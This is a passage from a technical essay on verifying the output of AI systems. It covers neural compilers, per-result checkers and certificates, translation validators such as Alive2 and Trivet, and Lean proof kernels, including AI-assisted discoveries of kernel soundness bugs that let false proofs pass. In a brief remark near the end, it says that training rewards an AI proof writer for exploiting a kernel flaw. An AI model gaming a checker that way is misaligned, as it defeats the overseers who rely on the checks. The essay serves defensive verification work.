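second output = 1 × first input + 0 × second input

When the input is true, encoded as 1 and 0, the units output 0 and 1, which encodes false. The theorem guarantees that the units match the program in this way for every Cajal program. According to Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, earlier compilers from programs to networks had no such theorem.

They then combined compiled and trained parts to handle images of handwritten digits. If the image shows a 1, the network should return it unchanged, and otherwise it should turn the image into a 1. They compiled the "if" and trained the parts that recognise a 1 and change the image. With the compiled part in place, the network learned faster and from less data. But if the trained part mistakes a 7 for a 1, the compiled "if" follows its source correctly and returns the 7 unchanged. The theorem covers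 the choice between the two actions, but nobody has a program that defines which images show a 1. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) extends the approach to loops, with a task in which the network uses a compiled loop and a trained blur to blur an image of the digit n exactly n times.

*The Neural Compiler* (Sheneman, 2026) compiles formulas from physics into modules that developers can combine with trained networks. The modules run a list of ordinary PyTorch operations, so they are less like conventional networks than Tracr's output is. The correctness theorem resembles CompCert's. It holds for every input that doesn't lead to an undefined operation, such as division by zero or the square root of a negative number, and it relies on PyTorch's arithmetic.

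In one experiment, Sheneman compiled 15 formulas exactly and used training only to find their physical constants. For 13 formulas, the constants were within 1 percent of the true values. For an oscillator formula, training got stuck and the error was over 95 percent, even though every operation in the compiled module still matched its source.

The newest work puts compiled programs inside existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) refers to projects that compiled a working processor and a file system into the weights of Qwen models, a family of open language models. LM2 embeds a small trained network in a larger model and exactly preserves the small network's calculations. One can state and check semantic preservation here, but because the source is a trained network, LM2 also copies anything false that network has learned.

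These examples show that weights can have a source as exact as any C program, so the objection applies only to trained networks. But probably no one will write such a source for a large language model. *Tracr* (2023) acknowledges that its compiler will probably never produce such a model, and presents compiled networks as test cases for tools that try to explain what trained networks do.

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes a method for training a restricted transformer that can then be converted automatically into a readable Python program. The program makes it much easier to see what the network does, but it can't serve as a specification of what the network should do, because it is derived from the network.

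### Properties that need no source

One can specify part of what a system should do without having a source for all of it. In proof-carrying code, a method Leroy discusses, the compiler supplies a certificate, which is a proof that the program has some stated property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. The user checks the certificate without comparing the program with its source, and doesn't need to trust the compiler or know what the program is for. A property of a learned system's output can likewise be stated independently of the weights and the training data.

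Some tasks allow a complete check because the question determines what counts as an answer. If a network gives 89 × 97 as the factors of 8,633, one multiplication can check the answer. Sorted lists, timetables that must avoid clashes, and formal proofs can also be checked completely. CompCert uses an unproved routine to assign variables to registers, then checks the result with a routine that has been proved correct.

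In other tasks, such as translating a program into another language or rewriting it to run faster, an AI system's input includes a specification, because the original program determines what the new one should do. When Together AI's agents rewrite a GPU routine, for example, the old routine determines the correct result, apart from rounding. Each rewrite therefore has a specification, even though the agents' weights have none. Proving that two programs match can still be difficult, and no method works for every pair.

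For many more tasks, we can specify only limits on what the system may do. An agent that edits documents might be allowed to write in only one folder, and a program can enforce this without judging the edits. Other limits concern how outputs may differ for similar inputs, such as a requirement that a tiny change to an image not change its category. These limits can prevent particular kinds of harm, but they don't make a system useful. An agent that never writes anything obeys the folder rule, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies Leroy's theorem.

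Karpathy has since put more weight on whether a computer can score a task's results. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he calls this "verifiability" and argues that networks can learn verifiable tasks especially well because they can practise them. Automatic scoring is a weaker requirement than a specification, since an AI-written program can pass every test and still be wrong. The tasks that AI systems learn best therefore overlap only partly with those that a checking layer can guarantee.

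Much everyday work is only partly checkable. If a model summarises a contract, a program can confirm that every quotation appears in the contract and that every sum of money matches, but not that the summary includes the clause that matters most to the person signing it.

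## Checking each result instead of the program that produced it

CompCert can rely on an unproved routine to assign variables to registers because a proved one checks each result. The same arrangement works for any producer, including a neural network. Let x be the input to a task, y the producer's output and w any extra evidence that comes with it. A checker is sound for a specification S if

the checker accepts (x, y, w) ⇒ S allows the output y for the input x.

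Nothing in this condition depends on how the producer found y, so even a producer under an attacker's control can only cause rejections.

### What the producer supplies

In translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman described in 1998, a separate validator compares a program before and after a compiler translates it and tries to prove that the new version preserves the meaning of the old one. The compiler supplies both versions but no extra evidence. Each proof covers only one program, so the validator must run again for the next. Necula later applied the method to GCC, a compiler that was not designed for such checking.

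Alive2 is a widely used translation validator for LLVM. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition it checks: where the original code returns a definite value, the new code must return the same value and do nothing undefined. This is much like the condition in Leroy's theorem. Alive2 uses a solver to search for an input that violates the condition. It accepts the translation if the solver proves that no such input exists, and reports a counterexample if the solver finds one.

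*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical translation. The original code shifts the 8-bit number 4 to the right by x places and keeps only the last bit. The new code tests whether x equals 2. In binary, 4 is 100, so the last bit is 1 after a shift of two places and 0 after any other shift of up to seven places. LLVM doesn't define the result of shifting an 8-bit number by eight or more places, so the new code may return anything then. The translation is therefore correct, no matter who or what proposed it.

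Proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee developed in the 1990s, requires the producer of a program to supply a proof that it is safe, so the checker only has to confirm the proof. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to make the trusted part as small as possible. Their checker accepts a program for the Sparc processor only if it comes with a proof that it never executes an illegal instruction or uses memory outside a given range. The trusted part has fewer than 2,700 lines, of which 1,865 are the specification. Most of the specification describes what each Sparc instruction does, and the definition of safety takes only 105 lines. The trusted parts of several Java virtual machines, which also run programs from untrusted sources, had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines.

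A proof of this kind covers every run of the program. A certifying algorithm instead supplies evidence for each answer separately, an approach that McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed in 2011. Suppose an algorithm reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A certifying version also supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

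84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The check takes a few multiplications and divisions, and doesn't depend on how the algorithm found −1 and 3.

### Five variables and three registers

Suppose a compiler has to translate this fragment for a processor with three free registers, R1, R2 and R3.

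```
a = first input
b = second input
c = third input
d = a + b
e = b - d
result = c * d + e
```

Two variables conflict, meaning they can't share a register, if the program needs both their values at the same time. The program needs a, b and c before the fourth line; b, c and d after it; and c, d and e after the fifth. The conflict graph has an edge between each conflicting pair.

```
   b --- d
  / \   / \
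 /   \ /   \
a --- c --- e
```

There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the variables to the registers, and only six of them put all conflicting variables in different registers. A search can easily make a wrong choice. If it puts a in R1 and d in R2, only R3 is left for b and c, which conflict with each other, so it has to go back and try again.

A simple method works well for code without branches, like this fragment. With branches and loops, the conflict graph can take any shape, and every known method for deciding whether three registers are enough can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign 100 variables to three registers. Practical compilers therefore rely on complicated rules of thumb.

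Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass over the lines of the graph. Suppose the producer puts a and d in R1, b and e in R2, and c in R3.

| Conflict | Registers | Different? |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | R1, R2 | yes |
| a and c | R1, R3 | yes |
| b and c | R2, R3 | yes |
| b and d | R2, R1 | yes |
| c and d | R3, R1 | yes |
| c and e | R3, R2 | yes |
| d and e | R1, R2 | yes |

If the producer had put e in R3, the program would overwrite c before the last line used it. The checker would reject this assignment because the sixth row would show R3 twice. The checker has to compute the conflicts itself, since a faulty producer could supply a graph without the edge between c and e. Computing which values the program still needs at each point takes more code than the pass over the graph, and that code belongs in the trusted base.

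An accepted assignment is valid but not necessarily good. An assignment that keeps all five variables in memory and loads each one when the program needs it would pass the check, but the program would run more slowly. Acceptance also doesn't show that the program needs three registers. A short certificate can show this in our example, because a, b and c all conflict with one another and so can't fit into two. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short for proving that a graph can't fit into three registers.

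CompCert's developers chose to check each register assignment because the search that produces it is much harder to prove correct than the check. Rinard (2026) writes in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* that builders of verified compilers typically prove the simpler optimisations directly and write proved checkers for the complex ones. Rideau and Leroy published a checker for register assignment in 2010, and Tristan and Leroy wrote others for reordering instructions and moving calculations out of loops.

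If a check fails, CompCert stops with an error, but some compilers continue without the rejected optimisation. One is Axon; an AI agent wrote its code and proofs under Rinard's supervision. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* describes another, a 2026 optimiser whose checker verifies every step. If the checker rejected every step, the optimiser would return the original program. A compiler can fall back like this because the unoptimised program is already correct.

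A register checker can also have an incomplete specification. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, reports that Axon at one point stored values in register x18, which macOS reserves. Axon's formal model describes the processor, which treats x18 as an ordinary register, so a proof based on the model could easily miss the mistake. A test program exposed it by giving a different result from a reference version. The agent then added a check that programs avoid x18 and two other reserved registers.

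### Verification leverage

Checking results saves effort only if the checker is much easier to trust than the producer. One can express the saving as verification leverage:

L = P / (C + S + n × k),

where P is the effort of trusting the producer directly, C and S are the efforts of trusting the checker and the specification, n is the number of results, and k is the cost of each check. All of them need a common unit, such as money.

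Suppose a direct audit of the producer would cost £100,000, the checker and specification together cost £5,000, and each check costs a penny. Checking 500,000 results costs another £5,000, so the leverage L, which is the audit cost divided by the total cost of checking, is 10. Checking 9.5 million results costs £95,000, and L falls to 1. For L to be at least 10, the total cost of checking must be no more than a tenth of the audit cost, so an easy check isn't enough if the specification takes years to write. Frequent changes to the producer favour checking, because a direct audit has to start again with each version. Over five versions, the audits cost five times as much, while the costs of the checker and specification stay the same.

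Appel and colleagues' line counts suggest a leverage of roughly 19 to 74 over the Java virtual machines, ignoring the effort of the checks and treating every line as equally hard to trust. For a large language model, P is unknown because nobody can audit the weights, however much effort they spend. Any task with a practical specification and checker therefore has enormous leverage, but such tasks are hard to find.

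Rinard measured something close to leverage by having a coding agent build three compiler optimisations twice, first with a proof that the optimisation is correct, and then without one but with a certificate for each program that a proved checker examines. The proved versions took the agent between six and ten hours each, and the checked versions took between 18 and 70 minutes, which is 8 to 20 times less. The checker also needed some improvements, and including the time spent on them reduces the ratio to between 3.5 and 4.3. This ratio still excludes the work of building the original checker, which already existed.

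The time each check took also mattered. On one small benchmark, checking the certificate for an optimisation called constant propagation took about 100 times as long as the optimisation itself. But on the largest benchmark, the checked version took about a tenth as long as the proved one, including the check. The agent had chosen slower methods for the proved version because they were easier to reason about.

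Checking each result offers no leverage for some tasks, such as the payroll program's calculation of each employee's payslip. To confirm that Ana's tax is right, a checker would need a specification with all the tax rules and would have to apply them to her record. It would be about as complicated as the tax calculation itself, so C + S would roughly equal P and the individual checks would push L below 1. The company would do better to audit the payroll program.

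Checking each result takes less work for users if someone else writes the specification. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind, called "proof-carrying output", and uses tax as one of its three case studies. An authority publishes a rule in a form that a computer can apply, so a thousand companies could share one specification. An AI system then returns each answer with a proof that it complies with the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof and the version of the checker, so that nobody can later alter them unnoticed. The paper excludes free-form prose from the scheme and leaves open whether the inputs are genuine and whether the published rule is right, so if an employee's record contains the wrong salary, the proof will confirm the wrong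 tax.

### Showing that something can happen, or that it can't

Certificates matter more for some answers than for others. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes hurdy-gurdy, a system that answers questions about what programs can do. It translates a program through several languages into a logical formula, and a solver searches for inputs that satisfy it.

Suppose a program squares its input in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest 64 binary digits, and a user wants to know whether it can return 4. The solver proposes the input 2, and the system runs the original program on 2 and gets 4. A mistake in a translator or the solver could have made the system miss this input, but it couldn't have made the system accept an input for which the program doesn't return 4. The user has to trust only the interpreter that runs the program and a small amount of code around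 it.

The same program cannot produce 3. Trying a few inputs can't establish this, because there are 2⁶⁴ of them, but a short argument can. The square of an even number leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, the square of an odd number leaves 1, and 3 leaves 3. Discarding the higher digits doesn't change this remainder. Hurdy-gurdy obtained a certificate for its own version of the argument, and a formally verified checker accepted it. A harder case was to show that no two numbers between 2 and 65,537 multiply to 2,147,483,647, which is prime. That certificate was 11.8 megabytes, but producing and checking it took less than five seconds.

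A certificate applies only to the formula that the solver received. If a translator produced the wrong formula, a valid certificate would prove nothing about the program. For a "no", the user therefore also has to trust every translation from the program to that formula, including the final conversion to true-or-false variables. For programs written in C, even a "yes" applies only to the compiled program, because hurdy-gurdy has no C interpreter to replay the source.

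In a small experiment, Kirsch put eight such questions to a language model, first without and then with access to hurdy-gurdy. Without it, the model answered seven correctly but wrongly guessed that 1,676,656,651, which is prime, had two factors in the permitted range. With hurdy-gurdy, it answered all eight correctly and could support each answer with a replay or a solver's result. A user without hurdy-gurdy would have had no independent way to tell the wrong answer from the right ones.

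### Checking translators that language models wrote

Language models wrote all of hurdy-gurdy's code, including the translators, and most of Kirsch's paper. No person reviewed the code for correctness. For most translators, the system runs both the original program and its translation, converts the translation's results back into the terms of the original, and compares the two. If they disagree at any step, the system reports the step and the value that differs.

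In one two-instruction test program, the first instruction jumped to an address beyond the end of the program. The interpreter correctly stopped there. The translator's author had handled only addresses that contain instructions, so the translated program got stuck without reporting that it had stopped. The comparison found the disagreement at the second step, and two other translators had the same fault.

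Kirsch counts 24 defects in the project's history. Comparisons of this kind, between translators, solvers and outside references, caught 15 of them, and audits and tests of the checking tools caught another seven. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects remain.

The comparison missed one serious defect. Both the interpreter and a translator for RISC-V, a family of processors, read the multiply instruction as an addition. A program that multiplied 6 by 7 would have returned 13 in both runs, and someone found the mistake only during a manual audit. Because the system relies on that interpreter for replays, if a user had asked whether the program could return 13, a replay would have wrongly confirmed that it could. The system now rejects instruction codes it doesn't recognise, and its decoder has been compared with 610 instructions from an independent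 formal model of RISC-V.

To see how often this could happen, for each of six instructions Kirsch put the same misreading into both the interpreter and the translator. The comparison missed all six. A second translation route, based on the independent model, exposed four, and an outside simulator exposed all six, one of them only after Kirsch added better test values. The checks caught all 55 faults that Kirsch put into the translator alone, but some similar faults had escaped in earlier rounds, before the tests were strengthened. Agreement between two programs is therefore weak evidence that they are correct if their authors could have made the same mistake, which is a particular concern when the same language model wrote both.

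Another defect was in the code that reads a certificate checker's result. It looked for the word "VERIFIED" in the output, but the checker reports failure as "NOT VERIFIED", so every certificate appeared to pass. A test with a deliberately false certificate revealed the defect, which tests with valid certificates could never have done.

### Learned components in compilers

A learned component can help a compiler without writing any code. Compilers contain many optimisation passes, and the best order for them depends on the program. The language model in *AwareCompiler* (2025) chooses a sequence of existing passes, which the compiler applies. In *ECCO* (2026), the model suggests what kinds of optimisation to attempt, and a separate search determines the exact order. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, any sequence does too, so a poor choice makes the program slower or larger but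 not wrong. The trusted base still includes all the passes, and an unusual order may expose a bug that the usual orders don't.

*Interactive Compiler Scheduling by Navigation* (2026) describes a similar system, Voya, which offers its model only steps that can lead to a valid way of organising a calculation. Voya can't find improvements that its scheduling language can't express. Models that write code directly have more freedom, but much of the benefit can be lost when the code has to be checkable. The same paper reports that Costa and colleagues had a model translate GPU routines into low-level code that outperformed the usual compiler's, but most of the advantage disappeared when they allowed only code that their verifier could handle.

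*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) describes a model trained to rewrite programs so that they calculate a value only when they need it. The checker Alive2 had to accept each rewrite, and when a rewrite failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Nineteen programs failed at first, and all passed after two to nine rounds. In 17 of the 19, the only errors were in syntax, so the first attempts rarely changed a program's meaning. The accepted programs took on average about twice as long to run as those from a hand-written optimiser, and only about 10 percent ran as fast or faster. Acceptance guarantees less for programs with loops, because Alive2 checks only a fixed number of repetitions.

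Xu and colleagues gave agents the more ambitious job of writing new optimisation rules for LLVM itself, such as the one that replaces a shift with a test for 2. Four models each made three attempts at 19 tasks. The researchers then applied each new rule to as many as 1,000 small programs. They used Alive2 to check correctness and another tool to estimate speed, since Alive2 doesn't measure performance, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) explains.

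| | Four AI models | Human developers |
|---|---|---|
| Test programs with a correct result that was no slower | 97.0–98.5% | 98.4% |
| Valid results that were faster | 8.8–16.5% | 16.4% |
| Tasks with at least one fully valid attempt in three | 63–79% | not applicable |

The last row is much lower than the first because one bad result on any test program failed the whole attempt. Alive2 found incorrect translations from three of the four models and none from the human developers, whose failures almost all involved slower code. However, Alive2 proved only that the individual test results were correct, so the rules could still be wrong on other programs. If LLVM adopted one of these rules, it would apply the rule to other people's programs unchecked, unless those people ran Alive2 each time they compiled.

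Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, uses a language model to help check translations. The model either writes a proof that a translation is correct or proposes an input for which it is wrong. A small proof checker, part of the Lean proof assistant, has to confirm either result, so a mistake by the model can't produce a wrong verdict. Trivet proved all 74 correct translations in their collection and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. On translations without loops, a refutation took about a minute on average and a proof took more than 11. This fits Kirsch's distinction, since one bad input is enough to refute a translation, while a proof has to cover every input.

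Of the 30 correct translations that both tools could attempt, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20. Liao and colleagues had chosen half of the 30 because Alive2 found them difficult, so Alive2 would normally prove a larger share. One of the difficult cases was the claim that dividing x by y, discarding the remainder and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Trivet proved the 32-bit version in under six minutes, while Alive2 had not finished after two hours. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per translation and Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. Trivet doesn't yet cover floating-point arithmetic or instructions that use memory, so it can't check the routines that run neural networks.

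## Proof checkers applied to proofs and programs written by AI

Trivet can leave its proofs to a language model because a proof kernel checks them. A proof kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that alone decides whether a formal proof is valid. It can check proofs of mathematical theorems as well as proofs about compiler translations. In 2026 Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by Claude. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Nobody will read all of it, so a mathematician who accepts the theorem on this evidence relies on a few thousand lines of kernel code and on the theorem's formal statement.

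### How a proof kernel works

Lean treats each statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and each proof of that statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

One can prove "if A and B, then B and A" by writing a function that takes a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B, and returns (b, a). The kernel computes the type of this function. The returned pair has type "B and A", as the statement requires, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the function returned (a, b) instead, the pair would have type "A and B", and the kernel would reject the proof.

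The kernel also has to calculate and to handle definitions of new types. To check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, it must work out that both sides are the same number. When someone defines the whole numbers as zero and everything reached from zero by adding one, the kernel generates the rule that allows proofs by induction, like the proof about insertion sort. Calculation and type definitions need much more code than pairs and functions.

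In a sound system, the statement False has no proof. A proof of False would make every other statement provable, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. People who want to show that a kernel is unsound therefore try to make it accept a proof of False.

People rarely write proof objects by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for a proof and pass it to the kernel. Users don't have to trust a tactic, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records a bug that made one of Lean's tactics, grind, treat two forms of the same number as different values. In one case, grind built a proof on this mistake, and the kernel rejected it. Users don't have to trust a language model that writes proofs either, because the kernel checks those proofs too.

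The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic, has about 500 lines. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has fewer than 5,000. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which has more than 200,000 theorems. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers, this takes about 16 minutes of processor time, compared with 34 for Lean's official kernel. The Fermat proof is about 2,600 times as long as Nanoda, so a person who reads Nanoda, the theorem and its definitions still reads far less than the full proof.

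AI systems have also found new theorems and supplied proofs that a computer can check. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that this can happen without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Both of these proofs also have computer-checkable versions, according to Terence Tao (November 2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

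Checking takes little time even for proofs like these. The arena's tests include a 1.5-gigabyte proof file named "navier-stokes-euler". Lean's official kernel checks it in about 11 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker takes about 16 seconds.

### A compression library with a proof

The same kernel can check proofs about programs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes an experiment by Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean. Morrison had Claude write a Lean version of zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and received little human guidance.

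Claude first wrote a readable version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. This version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then stated and proved theorems about it, the most important of which says that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gigabyte. When de Moura wrote, a faster version was in progress, along with a proof that it behaves identically to the readable one.

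Claude's proof needed a bound on the number of steps the program can take, and the size limit supplied one. The limit is unrelated to compression, and De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. Because it is a condition of the theorem, the theorem doesn't cover a two-gigabyte file.

zlib is a favourable case. It has a clear written standard and does one thing at a time, and de Moura acknowledges that a database or a distributed system would be harder.

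### Where 105 million tests found faults

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a program with correctness proofs in Lean. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had proofs, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. The agent tested it by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to look for crashes and memory errors. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

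It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere, one in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files and one in Lean's runtime.

Lean-zip's archive reader reads a compressed file's size from the archive's header and tries to reserve that much memory. If the header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program runs out of memory and crashes. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the size in the header with the real size of the archive. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, even in the original version of lean-zip, so the crash contradicts none of the theorems. Csmith's tests of CompCert similarly found bugs in the unproved front end and none in the proved passes. Someone who hears that lean-zip is "verified" could easily assume that the proofs cover the whole program.

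The fault in the runtime affected more programs, potentially any that used byte arrays, and it was present in every version of Lean 4 at the time. To store a byte array, the runtime, which is written in C++, adds 24 to the requested size and reserves that many bytes. The sum has to fit into 64 binary digits, and if it is too large, it starts again from zero, just as 99 + 24 would give 23 on a counter with two decimal digits. An enormous request can therefore make the runtime reserve only 23 bytes, and the program then writes past the end of them. Gopinathan reported the fault, and a fix was awaiting approval when the article appeared.

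Lean's proofs are about programs as mathematical objects, and a mathematical array can't overflow a block of memory. Applying lean-zip's theorem to a real computer requires trusting the compiler and the runtime as well as the kernel. The kernel had never checked the runtime, which is the executing layer here.

The absence of memory errors is stronger evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the round-trip theorem, which isn't about memory. Lean manages memory itself and prevents programs from reading outside an array, even in unproved code. This is probably why the archive reader stopped with an error message instead of corrupting anything. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, also credited Lean's type system when it called the code one of the most memory-safe it had analysed. Fuzzers that look for crashes would normally miss a program that silently returned the wrong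 data. The theorem rules out that failure for data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

### False proofs that kernels accepted

All of this depends on the kernel, and AI has made its flaws much easier to look for. By March 2026, AI-assisted searches had produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel.

However, Lean had been unsound before. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The Lean 4 developers added faster arithmetic on large numbers and support for more complicated types to the kernel, and these features introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro doubts that ordinary testing can find most such bugs, because they tend to be where the developer never thought anything could go wrong.

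On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found an exception. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof.

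The developers' account, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. When Lean's kernel processed certain complicated type definitions, it discarded part of the definition without checking it. Nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name elsewhere. In Kumar's proof, the part that Lean's kernel discarded contained an expression that the old version of Nanoda wrongly accepted.

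Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find bugs of this kind.

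More fixes came before and after this one.

| Date of fix | Who found the flaw | Where it was | Did Nanoda have a problem too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, using GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernel, but only when hostile code runs alongside it | No, the attack has to run inside Lean |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, using AI | Kernel's treatment of complicated types | Yes, a different bug |
| September 14 | Daniel Selsam, using OpenAI's internal models | Kernel's memory of earlier comparisons | No |
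| September 14 | Selsam, as above | Kernel's test for whether something is a proposition | Yes, it accepted the same false proof |
| September 14 | Selsam, as above | Runtime's count of how many times an object is in use | No |

The table leaves out several fixes from August. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) treats the first July bug as less serious because hostile code running in the same process as the kernel already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

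September's flaw was in Lean's runtime; the kernel's logic was correct. Lean counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count had only 32 bits, and on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built proof could make it overflow. The runtime then freed an object that the kernel was still using, and Selsam used this to prove False. The flaw resembles the overflow that Gopinathan's fuzzers found in April, but this one made the checker itself unsound.

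The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that all three September flaws require deliberately constructed input. Mathematicians' ordinary proofs are unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident, so the flaws don't cast doubt on them. The danger is greater with AI systems trained to get proofs accepted, because that training rewards a proof that exploits a kernel flaw as much as a valid one.

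### Proofs that also rely on the compiler

Trail of Bits, a security company, found another false proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code, this one a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside the kernel's logic. Lean has an option called native evaluation, which runs a long calculation as compiled machine code and accepts the result as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. This is faster than calculating in the kernel, but it adds the compiler and runtime to the trusted base.

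The false proof uses an operation that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was far beyond the end of the text, Lean's mathematical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof could combine the two results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

In Lean, an operation had one meaning in its definition and another in the code that carried it out. A BCPL interpreter that rounds −3.4 to −4 has the same kind of fault. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. Users can also protect themselves with a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, but the command listed a fourth for the false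 proof.

### Several kernels or a smaller one

In February 2026, before any of these discoveries, de Moura had argued that a trustworthy platform needs a kernel small enough to audit completely, and independent versions of it in other languages as cross-checks. For example, if each kernel has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that a determined searcher can find, and the flaws occur independently, there is a 1 percent chance that two kernels both have such a flaw and a 0.1 percent chance that three all do.

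The Collatz case is partly consistent with this. Kumar needed two separate bugs, and the developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. But this protection is weaker than it sounds, because a single proof could exploit a different bug in each kernel. Someone who collects known bugs can also attack anyone who is a week behind on updates.

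September's flaw in the test for propositions is worse for the argument, because Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted the same false proof for the same reason. The calculation above doesn't apply to flaws that kernels share. Kirsch had found the same weakness in hurdy-gurdy, where an interpreter and a translator both read "multiply" as "add". Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, had the July flaw because Carneiro had adapted its treatment of type definitions from the official kernel, but the developers believe it didn't have the September flaw. Adding kernels helps to the extent that their authors worked separately and made different mistakes.

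After the Collatz disproof, Lean's developers promised more testing, defensive checks and independent kernels, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). By September the official kernel checked the induction rules it generates instead of assuming they were right. Lean also began to require a recent version of GMP, the library it uses for very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

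Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, Nanoda, Lean4Lean, and two that have correctness proofs, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust). In 2024, Carneiro argued for proving kernels correct, alongside testing them and writing independent versions, because a proof covers cases that no developer thought to test. Users must still trust other components, since some kernel has to check the proof about con-leche, and con-leche runs on a compiler and a runtime. The proof also depends on an accurate formal account of Lean's rules.

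The arena lets people compare kernels directly. In late November 2026 it tested 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and TeX, on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Twenty-seven accepted none of the invalid proofs, though some of those declined to judge a few or ran out of time. The other nine each accepted between one and six. Lean4Lean accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones, including "navier-stokes-euler", which is inconvenient but doesn't make it unsound. The site publishes most of its tests, so authors can fix their checkers to pass them, and a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered flaws.

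Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs and may have more, but he questions why Lean's kernel needs to do so much. Isabelle and HOL Light have no built-in rules for complicated types and recursive functions. Ordinary library code constructs them from simpler principles. Because the kernel checks each step, a mistake in that code can make a construction fail but can't produce a false theorem. If Lean worked this way, the part that mishandled type definitions in July would have been outside the trusted base.

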